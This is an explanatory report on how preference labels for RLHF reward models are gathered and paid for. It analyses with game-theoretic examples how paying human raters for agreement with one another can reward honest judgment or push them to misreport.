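# Paying Human Raters for Agreement: Incentives and Honesty in Preference Data for Reward Models

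## How preference labels are collected and paid for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for tasks where no program can check the response, such as writing a condolence letter. They pay raters to read two responses to the same prompt and report which is better. Each report is a preference label. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these labels to score any response, then train the language model to write responses that score well.

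Raters are hard to supervise because there is no answer key to check their labels against. Labels from a rater who skims and clicks at random look much like anyone else's. One remedy is to pay a rater when her label matches another rater's label on the same item. This gives her a reason to read carefully, since two careful readers will tend to agree, but also a reason to report what she expects the other rater to say, regardless of her own view. Which incentive is stronger depends partly on the payment rule and partly on how developers already collect labels, choose raters and treat disagreement.

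### From a prompt to a reward score

Suppose a user asks for a short email turning down a wedding invitation. A language model's word choices are partly random, so the developer can generate two different emails, A and B, with the same model or with two different ones. A rater then sees both emails next to the prompt.

Raters record their preferences in different ways. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the system behind an early Anthropic assistant. Raters chatted with the model, saw two responses at each of its turns and chose one to continue with. They also recorded how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest setting and counted the rest equally. OpenAI asked raters for more when it built InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' requests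 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each rater saw four to nine responses, graded each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted in one pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step solved the problem.

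To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a choice:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is for each label

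loss = −ln P(the chosen response beats the rejected one)

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores email A at 1.2 and email B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that a rater will choose A. If she chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If she chooses B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The training update to the scores is proportional to the prediction error, which is 0.31 if she chooses A and 0.69 if she chooses B. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore changes the scores more than twice as much here as one that confirms it. The calculation uses only the scores and the label, so a random click has the same effect as a careful choice of the same email.

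The formula can represent disagreement. If ten raters judge the two emails and seven choose A, the total loss is smallest when the predicted probability is 70%, which puts the gap between the scores at ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to RLHF, reports that many prominent deployments use the majority's choice as the label and disregard the rest as noise. A seven-to-three split then looks the same as a unanimous vote, and nothing in the data for that pair stops the gap from growing. Even without a majority vote, training can follow a voting rule. The survey shows that, given unlimited data and free choice of scores, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by how often a random rater prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative, a rule known as the Borda count. The usual interpretation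 of the model obscures this because it treats raters as interchangeable observers of one common truth and their differences as error. Treating agreement between two raters as a sign of good work relies on a similar assumption.

### Recruitment, instructions and pay

Most raters in published projects are freelancers recruited through sites such as Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or through labelling companies such as Scale AI. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) judged many pairs of summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early raters before drafting instructions. New raters were paid to train on a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. Those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on. In the main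 collection, most pairs went to a single rater, but 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so that the team could compare raters. The researchers showed raters their disagreements, held office hours and fired the lowest performers.

For *WebGPT*, which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, Nakano and colleagues (2021) gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a four-part test. Two parts measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, with a soft cutoff at 75%. The third graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, and the fourth asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The written guidelines told raters to put helpfulness first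 when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were less strict with raters. They spot-checked raters' writing but did not filter on agreement, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge well. They largely let raters decide what counted as helpful or harmful. When the team chose whom to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. WebGPT's data was similarly concentrated, with five contractors supplying around half.

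More recent collection is larger and more specialised, at least in public datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of languages other than English had to be fluent in them. Three to five people judged each pair of responses independently. They chose one of six grades, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could not choose a tie. Raters were allowed to search the web but not to use a language model.

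In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best open examples. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that outsiders normally don't see. Lambert says that in a typical contract of about $500,000, the two sides use the early batches to narrow down what they want and throw much of that data away.

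Published detail on pay is scarcer still. Stiennon and colleagues paid an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons a rater completed. Bai and colleagues paid by the task on MTurk and could pay by the hour on Upwork. They aimed well above California's minimum wage, raised the rate when a slower model made tasks longer, and gave bonuses to MTurk raters who ran into technical faults. These are all forms of flat pay, meaning that a rater's earnings do not depend on which response she picks. Flat pay still affects behaviour. Bai and colleagues observed that payment by the task encouraged quicker conversations, and their regular MTurk raters supplied 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a usual week, although there were about as many raters from Upwork. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) surveyed machine-learning application papers and found that 31 of the 45 involving original human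 labelling gave no information about compensation. Few of those papers can have concerned RLHF, so the figure is only a rough guide to reporting habits.

### What the agreement rates measure

OpenAI's first experiments with language models and human preferences gave raters four options at a time. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) report in the main text of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they agreed with Scale AI's raters 38% of the time on the sentiment of a passage and 46% of the time on summaries, compared with 25% expected by chance. Later projects reported agreement on pairs, where chance agreement is 50%.

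| Project | Raters with researchers | Raters with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 73 ± 3% | 72% |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | 74% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | – | 72.6 ± 1.5% (screened), 77.3 ± 1.3% (unscreened) |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | about 63% | – |

Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one subset of the summaries, slightly less often than raters agreed with researchers. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this is a lot of disagreement, and carelessness cannot explain all of it. Agreement between raters and researchers varied with the difficulty of the pair and the skill of the rater, from about 65% for the hardest pairs and weakest raters to about 85% for the easiest pairs and strongest raters. When researchers discussed a comparison among themselves, their agreement rose to about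 95%, though discussion may have aligned their judgments without improving them.

In the InstructGPT study, raters whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreement with researchers agreed with one another less often than raters who had taken no screening test. Choosing raters for agreement with researchers therefore does not necessarily produce raters who agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues did not design the study to test screening, so the result doesn't show that the test did harm.

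Recent datasets report agreement figures that look much higher, but most of the rise comes from filtering. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports agreement as weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and large differences count much more than small ones. The raw labels scored 0.489. The team then kept the three closest labels for each pair of responses and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The 2025 dataset, which went through the same first step, has a kappa of 0.890. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and the removal of under-performing raters as well as the filter.

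The scale runs from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, with no zero. Four labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 fail the filter, because the closest three span four points. Five labels always pass, even if chosen at random, because at least three must fall on the same side of zero and therefore span at most two points. A kappa of 0.89 after this filtering measures agreement among the labels that were kept, and is weak evidence of how often two raters would agree on a new pair.

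*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a study of how far AI assistants support people's agency, had 468 ordinary crowd raters on Prolific score 900 assistant responses, with about five assessments per response. Agreement between each rater and the average of the others was 0.320 on a coefficient called alpha, where 1 again means perfect agreement. This is far below NVIDIA's 0.89, although the two figures are not exactly comparable because these raters scored single responses and the coefficients differ.

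It is unclear whether filtering helps the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter data generally hurt accuracy. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than omitting them, and leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help. Reliability improved when they took the most common of three raters' labels, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. NVIDIA's filtered data produced reward models with leading benchmark scores, but NVIDIA also used specialist raters and newer responses, so it is unclear what effect filtering had.

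### Agreement as a statistic, a test and a wage

Developers use agreement in different ways, which give raters different incentives. The simplest use is to describe the data, which gives raters no reason to change their answers because nobody acts on the result. Anthropic's 63% agreement figure is an example, since the researchers calculated it after collecting the labels and had chosen their raters on other grounds.

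Developers also use agreement to decide who gets the work, and they document this openly. Ouyang and colleagues used it to hire raters, and Stiennon and colleagues used it to choose which trainees to keep. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard screening criteria. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe checks by experts as the industry's main method of quality control.

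Payment for agreement is much less well documented. Liu and colleagues list contracts that compare raters with one another among the methods in crowdsourcing research. The two teams that spell out their pay terms, at OpenAI in 2020 and at Anthropic in 2022, describe no bonus for matching. But developers often hire raters through labelling companies, and the developers' papers do not reproduce those companies' contracts with raters. Unless a company publishes its terms, a claim that it ties bonuses to agreement has to rely on raters' accounts or press reports. These are weaker evidence than published terms because raters see their payouts but may have to guess the formula.

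When raters must pass agreement checks to keep their jobs, they have a financial incentive to agree with the checker even if every label earns the same fee. Suppose a rater's job is worth $200 a week more to her than her next best option and has 20 weeks left, so keeping it is worth $4,000. If her honest labels give her a 70% chance of passing the next check, and labels that imitate the checker's taste give her a 90% chance, honesty costs her an expected 20% of $4,000, or $800. Bai and colleagues describe a similar incentive in standard quality control, in which researchers mix in gold questions (items with an answer fixed in advance) and compare raters on shared items. They write that raters have an incentive to match the gold answers, and novices to match experienced raters. In each case, a rater gains by guessing the preferences of whoever she is checked against, whether researchers or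 other raters.

Anthropic's team also found a reason to distrust agreement scores. When raters reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to score lower, because the better response was harder to identify in sophisticated conversations. If their jobs had depended on these scores, raters would have had an incentive to stick to easy topics.

### Signals, priors and equilibrium

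Two raters are enough to introduce the terms game theory uses for people whose earnings depend on each other's choices. Ana and Ben each read the two wedding emails and judge separately which is better. Ana's judgment is a private signal, because Ben can't see it and the developer sees only what she reports. The same is true of Ben's. Before reading, both believe that A and B are equally likely to be the better email and that a careful reader spots the better one 80% of the time. These beliefs form a common prior, meaning that everyone holds them in advance and knows that the others do too.

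Ana reads the emails and concludes that A is better. Given the prior, she is 80% confident. She is less sure that Ben came to the same conclusion. He did so with probability 0.8 if A really is better and 0.2 if it isn't, so she puts the probability that he agrees with her at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Suppose the developer pays Ana and Ben $1 each if their reports match. If Ben reports his signal, Ana expects 68 cents from reporting A and 32 cents from reporting B, so she does best to report what she thinks. The same holds for Ben if Ana is honest. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This is called a truthful equilibrium.

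The same payment supports other equilibria. Suppose both raters always choose the email on the left, and both see the emails in the same order. They match every time and earn $1 a pair without reading the emails, 47% more than they would earn if both reported honestly. If Ana alone switched to reporting her honest view, she would lose money whenever she preferred the email on the right. Neither rater gains by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but it is uninformative because the reports no longer depend on the emails.

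Under flat pay, Ana earns the same for either answer, so she gains nothing by guessing Ben's view or by reading the emails. Liu and colleagues base their model of raters on the lack of incentive to read. In their model, a rater either judges a pair carefully, which takes effort, or labels it by a coin toss. Under matching pay, if Ben reads carefully and reports honestly, Ana expects 68 cents from doing the same and 50 cents from tossing a coin. She will read carefully if she values the effort at less than the extra 18 cents a pair.

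## What counts as an honest preference judgment

When Ana and Ben compared the two wedding emails, both were looking for the same thing, and Ana's own view was her best guide to Ben's. In real labelling tasks, an instruction to choose the better response often leaves open whose standard applies. A rater could take it to mean the response they prefer, the one the guideline favours, or the one most raters would choose.

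### One pair, three questions

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Response A is long and friendly and covers every step, but it makes a false claim about why the method works. Response B is accurate but leaves out the final rinse. Ana, a former carpet cleaner, spots the error, distrusts A and prefers B. She expects most people to miss the error and guesses that 70% of raters will choose A. Which response a guideline favours depends on its priorities. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT would arguably favour A for training labels, where helpfulness came first, and B in the final evaluations, where truthfulness and harmlessness did.

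Ana's honest answer is therefore B if the developer wants her own preference and A if the developer wants a forecast of what other raters will choose. If the developer wants her to apply the guideline, her honest answer could be either.

If the developer pays her $1 for matching a randomly chosen rater, she can expect to earn 70 cents by reporting A and 30 cents by reporting B. Her opinion of the advice and the text of the guideline affect these amounts only as clues to what the other rater will report, so paying for a match best fits the question about most raters. Ana's own view was a good clue with the wedding emails because she knew nothing else about Ben, but it is a weaker clue with the rug because she knows that her experience sets her apart from other raters.

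If a guideline is clear enough that nearly every rater would apply it in the same way, most of them will choose the response it favours, so paying for agreement rewards Ana for following it. A vague guideline does not have this effect.

Sometimes a developer does want raters to report what other people think. *NormBank* (2023) describes a dataset of social norms for which workers on MTurk listed the circumstances that make a behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in. The task encouraged workers to describe observable social life rather than make moral judgments, so someone who finds a custom silly can still honestly call it expected. The danger is that a developer trains a reward model on forecasts of the majority view and mistakes them for the raters' own preferences. Nobody can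 spot this mistake from a single label, because raters record forecasts and preferences with the same click.

### Honesty, accuracy, effort and consistency

A label is honest if the rater uses it to report what she concluded about the question she was asked. It is accurate if it is right by some outside standard, whether or not she believes it. Effort is the work she put into judging the pair, and consistency is whether she would give the same pair the same label again.

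Honesty, accuracy, consistency and effort can each occur without the others. A rater who skims two answers about tax law, vaguely prefers the wrong one and reports that preference is honest, but she is neither careful nor accurate, and she may prefer the other answer next week. A rater who picks the correct answer by tossing a coin is accurate, but not honest, careful or consistent. Someone who always clicks on the left is consistent as long as the order stays the same, but has read nothing and has no view to report. A rater might also study both answers, correctly work out which is better, and then report the other because she expects her colleagues to choose it. Her report is then neither honest nor accurate, and her choices are inconsistent if her guess about her colleagues changes from week to week.

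An annotator who sees an error and ignores it is dishonest, while one who never looks is only careless, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice because both leave the same labels. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined how people corrected emissions tables that an AI system had already annotated, and found a weak tendency to save work by underreporting errors. Participants with a more negative view of AI made more corrections, including unnecessary ones, but were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through.

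Consistency is an ambiguous sign of quality, which complicates any scheme that pays raters for repeating their earlier answers. Annotators who improve must change some answers, so a changed label can be a sign of learning. But in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), where people labelled attempts at social influence over more than one round, the groups that changed fewer answers tended to show more signs of improvement.

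### How strongly a payment rule can favour the truth

Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible if people do best under it by reporting truthfully. This guarantee can be stronger or weaker, depending on what it assumes about everyone else. Here U(x, y) is a rater's expected payoff when she follows strategy x and the others follow y, and T is the strategy of reporting one's private signal. The table applies each version of the guarantee to the $1 matching payment for the wedding emails.

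| Guarantee | Condition | Does matching pay meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is a best reply to truthful peers | U(T, T) ≥ U(x, T) for every x | Yes: honesty earns 68 cents, always choosing the left email earns 50 |
| Truth is the best-paid equilibrium | As above, and U(T, T) ≥ U(x, x) for every other equilibrium x | No: if both always choose the left email, each earns $1 |
| Truth is best whatever others do | U(T, y) ≥ U(x, y) for every x and y | No: if Ben always chooses the left email, Ana should too |

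A payment rule has a truthful equilibrium if each rater does best by telling the truth when the others do too. This property alone gives Ana a reason to be honest only if she believes Ben is honest. If the truthful equilibrium is also the best-paid one, raters can't earn more by settling together on another. The strongest property is that truth is Ana's best choice whatever Ben does, so she needs no beliefs about him. Economists call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, or strategyproofness.

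Because the conditions require honest reporting only to be "at least as good as" the alternatives, flat pay satisfies all three, including the strictest. Once Ana has read a pair, she earns the same whatever she reports, so flat pay gives her no reason to choose the truth over a lie.

Flat pay is the same whatever Ana reports, so it neither rewards nor penalizes honesty, and anything else she cares about can decide what she does. If saying what she thinks is worth one cent to her, she will report her true preference on the rug pair. Under matching pay, she expects 70 cents for reporting A and 30 cents for reporting B, so she will report her true preference, B, only if honesty is worth more than 40 cents to her.

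### Labels with no preference behind them

All these conditions assume that the rater has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that raters often have none. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

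Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum by how much they reveal about the rater's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing, because the rater has no preference and answers only to complete the task. A constructed preference reveals something, but the rater forms it on the spot from whatever stands out and might judge differently if the wording changed. A genuine preference reveals the most and tends to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings. The researchers add a category for measurement artifacts, such as a label from a rater who misunderstood the task.

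Raters with a non-attitude have no preference between the responses. If they have to pick one anyway, as NVIDIA's no-tie rule can require, they aren't lying, because no truthful answer is available. Paying them for matching another rater gives them a reason to look for any feature that the other rater will also notice.

To find out where a label falls on the spectrum, the team proposes showing raters the same item again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or comparing answers to different items that involve the same value. When raters choose between two responses, the repeat test measures how often they make the same choice twice, and a rater choosing at random would do so about 50% of the time. The team estimates that adding 5% repeats to a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to the $5,000 cost, and recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That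 is enough to catch random clicking but not to rank careful raters, because someone who repeats her choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from 65% to 95% on 20 repeats. None of these tests can detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while her colleagues take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

The researchers looked for unstable judgments in two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where one person's scores for identical responses from the same model to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four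 as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The constructed preferences included one rater's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

These cases show that instability happens, but not how often, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. The team also classified them partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content, which helps explain why every inconsistent score on a greeting was labeled a non-attitude. The broader estimates are less reliable. The main analysis counts 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, or 20%, while an appendix using the same similarity threshold finds 55% among 43,933 pairs. Only 65 of the 136 involved an identical prompt and response. In most of the others, the responses differed, and a rater can reasonably give different responses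 different scores.

PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, which allowed a test of whether wording affected scores. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. But average scores for these two requests also differed by 15 points, so raters as a group may have seen a real difference.

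Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They sorted prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme were no more alike than scores picked at random. The more consistent half of raters, those below the median ratio, scored prompts 13 points higher for harm, on average, than the other half. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared the majority verdicts from the full pool with those from each half.

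This test's main weakness is that it never compares two scores for the same item. A rater who scores a mild privacy question at 10 and a request for help with stalking at 90 has a high variance because she can tell them apart, while one who scores every privacy prompt at 90 looks consistent. The filter may therefore select stricter raters rather than raters with firmer preferences, and a stricter panel would flip some verdicts even if its preferences were no firmer. The appendix also doesn't explain how the 18.6% figure was calculated. It reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. If the percentage combines both counts, it overstates the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

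The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They expect many comparisons to reflect stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their data consists of scores for single items, so it is only indirect evidence about choices between two responses. It still undermines the assumption that every label starts from a private signal, especially for harm and other contested values.

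### How training and wording change the answer

Even when a rater's values are settled, developers can influence how she turns them into a choice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring and then compared short stretches of two routes. Sometimes one route had earned more points so far while the other had made better progress towards the destination. A participant who judges by points prefers the first route, while one who judges by the quality of the driver's decisions prefers the second. Because all participants had learned the same scoring, the researchers could vary how people chose without changing what they valued.

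The researchers trained ten participants to choose by points and ten to choose by the quality of decisions. Each group followed its rule more closely than ten participants without this training. When the researchers then switched to a different game, only the points rule carried over. They suspect that judging decisions in an unfamiliar game tired people out.

Wording had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices significantly towards points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift. Each group had only nine people, and judging routes in a game differs from judging AI responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rules they studied mostly coincide when a language model gives a single response, and they expect their method to matter more for longer tasks.

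The labels in these experiments changed without anyone having to lie. Two honest raters with different training can disagree, and both would lose money if pay depended on matching. Training raters in one rule should raise their agreement, but it won't necessarily improve the data. When the researchers assumed the points rule in learning from both groups, the choices of participants trained on points produced worse reward models than those of untrained participants. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards under that rule.

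### Raters who want to steer the model

A rater may understand the question and have a clear preference but still misreport it to influence the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgment to instil norms in a system they believed they were training. This problem is separate from pay for agreement, because such a rater has a reason to misreport even if every label earns her the same fee.

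*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care only about how the trained model behaves. One example has two raters and two qualities, which we can call detail and warmth. Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 only warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so the model learns to give A and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her apparent value for A falls to 0, which lowers A's total to 0.5. B still totals 0.75, so the model learns to give B. Rater 1 then gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets 0.

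Two published methods for combining diverse preferences are provably open to this kind of manipulation, and in the worst case a single strategic rater can ruin the result for everyone. A classic theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof method, one that fully prevents such manipulation, must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. With k raters, either approach can leave the group with as little as 1/k of the benefit it could have had. For the roughly 40 contractors behind InstructGPT, that would be 2.5%, although this bound describes the worst possible mix of preferences, not a typical one.

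The proposed compromise is to estimate the weight each rater gives to each quality, then take the median across raters. If five raters' weights on warmth are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last rater claims 50, the average jumps from 3 to 12 but the median stays at 3. The estimates contain errors, so some incentive to lie remains, but the bound on the possible gain from lying halves each time the number of labels per rater quadruples. The proof assumes that training can adjust each quality independently, which is a strong assumption for language models because making a response more detailed usually makes it longer.

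Another approach is to charge people for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals with different specialties, that share the cost of adapting one model. Each group reports a reward model describing its preferences, and the provider trains for the highest total benefit, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Without payments, a group usually gains by exaggerating its preferences. If it gives every response some value but values some more than others, it can always do better by understating the value of the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report.

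Sun and colleagues remove this incentive by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which in its basic form charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the example with detail and warmth, rater 2 loses the 0.5 he would have got from A because of rater 1's lie. Rater 1 would have to pay 0.5 to gain 0.25, so he would do better to tell the truth. This is true whatever the others report, which is the strongest form of incentive compatibility. But the participants here are customers paying for a model they will use, whereas a labelling company that pays raters by the item has no comparable charge to adjust. The calculation also requires the provider to know how much each report changes the outcome for everyone else.

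Matching pay discourages some steering, because a rater who pushes an unusual preference matches other raters less often and so earns less. It also discourages Ana from reporting her honest preference for the accurate advice about the rug. In both cases the developer sees only a label that differs from most of the others.

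## Paying raters when they match

The $1 payment that tempted Ana to choose the flawed rug advice is an example of output agreement. Two raters judge the same item without communicating, and each earns a fixed sum if their reports match and nothing if they differ. This is the simplest form of peer prediction, a family of rules that pay raters based on other raters' reports and need no answer key. The computer scientists von Ahn and Dabbish coined the term "output agreement" in 2008 for online games in which two strangers score by typing the same answer.

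### When an honest report is the best reply

Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, give a short proof of when the rule rewards honesty. Suppose a rater has seen x and her peer is honest. Write Pr[y | x] for the probability she gives to her peer having seen y. If a match pays C, she can expect to earn C × Pr[y | x] by reporting y. She therefore earns most by naming the answer that her peer most probably saw, and honesty is her best reply when that is also the answer she saw herself:

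Pr[x | x] > Pr[y | x] for every other answer y

In one of their examples, a rater chooses among three answers, x, y and z. Before looking, she thinks y is the most likely. After seeing z, she believes that her peer saw x with probability 0.2, y with probability 0.3 and z with probability 0.5. If a match pays $1, she expects 50 cents from reporting z and at most 30 cents from either other answer, so she reports z. With only two answers, the condition for honest reporting is that she thinks her peer more likely than not saw what she saw.

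This proof requires raters to put a lot of trust in their own observations, but they don't have to start from the same beliefs, and the developer doesn't have to know what they believe. That trust is reasonable for two people counting the customers in a restaurant at the same moment. Faltings and colleagues point out that it is less reasonable for a customer who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation. She may conclude that she got a bad sample and that most other buyers are satisfied. Paying her to match another buyer then gives her a reason to report satisfaction.

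A rater comparing two AI responses can be in the same position. Suppose that the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, that all raters know this, and that a careful rater identifies the better response 70% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. These figures are invented for illustration.

Ana reads a pair and judges the shorter response better. In every 100 pairs, 20 have a better shorter response, and she recognises 14 of them. The other 80 have a better longer response, and she misjudges 24 of those. So she favours the shorter response in 38 pairs and is right in 14. If Ben reads carefully and reports honestly, he will say "shorter" 70% of the time in those 14 pairs and 30% of the time in the other 24. The probability that he agrees with her is

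(14 × 0.7 + 24 × 0.3) / 38 = 0.447

When Ana judges the shorter response better, she expects 44.7 cents from reporting honestly and 55.3 cents from saying "longer". When she judges the longer response better, the honest report earns more, because Ben agrees with her 66% of the time. She therefore earns the most on average by saying "longer" on every pair, which only requires her to see which response takes up more of the screen.

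| Ana's strategy | Ben reports honestly | Ben always says "longer" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 58 cents | 62 cents |
| Always says "longer" | 62 cents | $1 |

Honest reporting was at least an equilibrium with the wedding emails, but it isn't one here, because Ana gains 4 cents a pair by abandoning it even if Ben stays honest. She also doesn't have to do the reading.

Ana favours the shorter response in 38 pairs, but it is better in only 14 of them, so someone who combined her reading with the 80% base rate would sensibly guess "longer". But a program that counts words could produce that label for free. The developer pays for Ana's reading because it is evidence about which pairs are exceptions, where the shorter response is better. If many raters reported honestly, about 70% would say "shorter" on each exception, so a majority vote would identify it. The exceptions disappear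 from the data if all the raters say "longer".

In this setup, honesty is the best reply only if the raters' accuracy is higher than the share of pairs in which the longer response is better. Raters who are right 70% of the time will report honestly if the longer response is better in 65% of pairs, but not if it is better in 75%. The wedding emails met this condition easily because neither was favoured in advance.

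Comparing Ana with a large panel would make her pay depend less on which rater she is paired with, but in the running example it would also strengthen the temptation to misreport. The majority of a large, honest panel would nearly always be right, so Ana would match it 37% of the time by honestly reporting "shorter" and 63% of the time by saying "longer". Kamar and Horvitz (2012), in *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, warn that workers can manipulate both rewards for agreeing with a peer and rewards for agreeing with the system's final answer. They propose paying each worker for how well her report helps to predict the consensus of the others. This is fairer to a good worker who is paired with a bad one, but it requires an accurate statistical model of how workers report, and it applies to tasks with a correct answer.

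Faltings and colleagues prove that a payment rule that collects only raters' answers cannot make honesty strictly best for every set of expectations raters might start with. Two raters with different initial expectations can see different things and still end up with the same beliefs about what a third will report. Each possible report then has the same expected payment for both of them, so the same report is best for both. Since they saw different things, at least one of them has to misreport to get the highest expected payment.

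### Preferences that come in degrees

So far, Ana's reading has led her to one of two verdicts, "shorter" or "longer". Real readers also form a view of how much better a response is, but they have to reduce it to a choice between two options. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this makes output agreement considerably more fragile.

Their main illustration is essay grading. A grader's impression of an essay is a number, the sum of the essay's quality, which is the same for every grader, and noise specific to her. Quality and noise both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread. Suppose a teacher asks graders to pass every essay that strikes them as better than 0.1 and pays them for matching. If graders perceived only "pass" or "fail", the rule would work, because a grader who saw a pass would think there was a 0.64 probability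 that her peer saw one too, and a grader who saw a fail would think the same with probability 0.69. But if a grader's impression is 0.11, the probability that her peer's impression is also above 0.1 is only about 0.48, so she is more likely to match if she fails the essay.

This is because, on average, half of any unusual impression is noise. A grader whose impression is 0.11 expects her peer's to be about 0.055. She would need an impression above 0.2 to expect her peer's to be above 0.1, so 0.2 becomes the sensible bar for her. Once everyone uses 0.2, the sensible bar becomes 0.4, then 0.8, and eventually graders fail every essay. Frongillo and colleagues, who call the rule "entirely useless" for this example, find the same result in a slower version where only a few graders adjust at a time. If the teacher sets the bar below zero, graders drift towards passing everything. A bar at exactly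 zero is an equilibrium, but any small error moves graders away from it.

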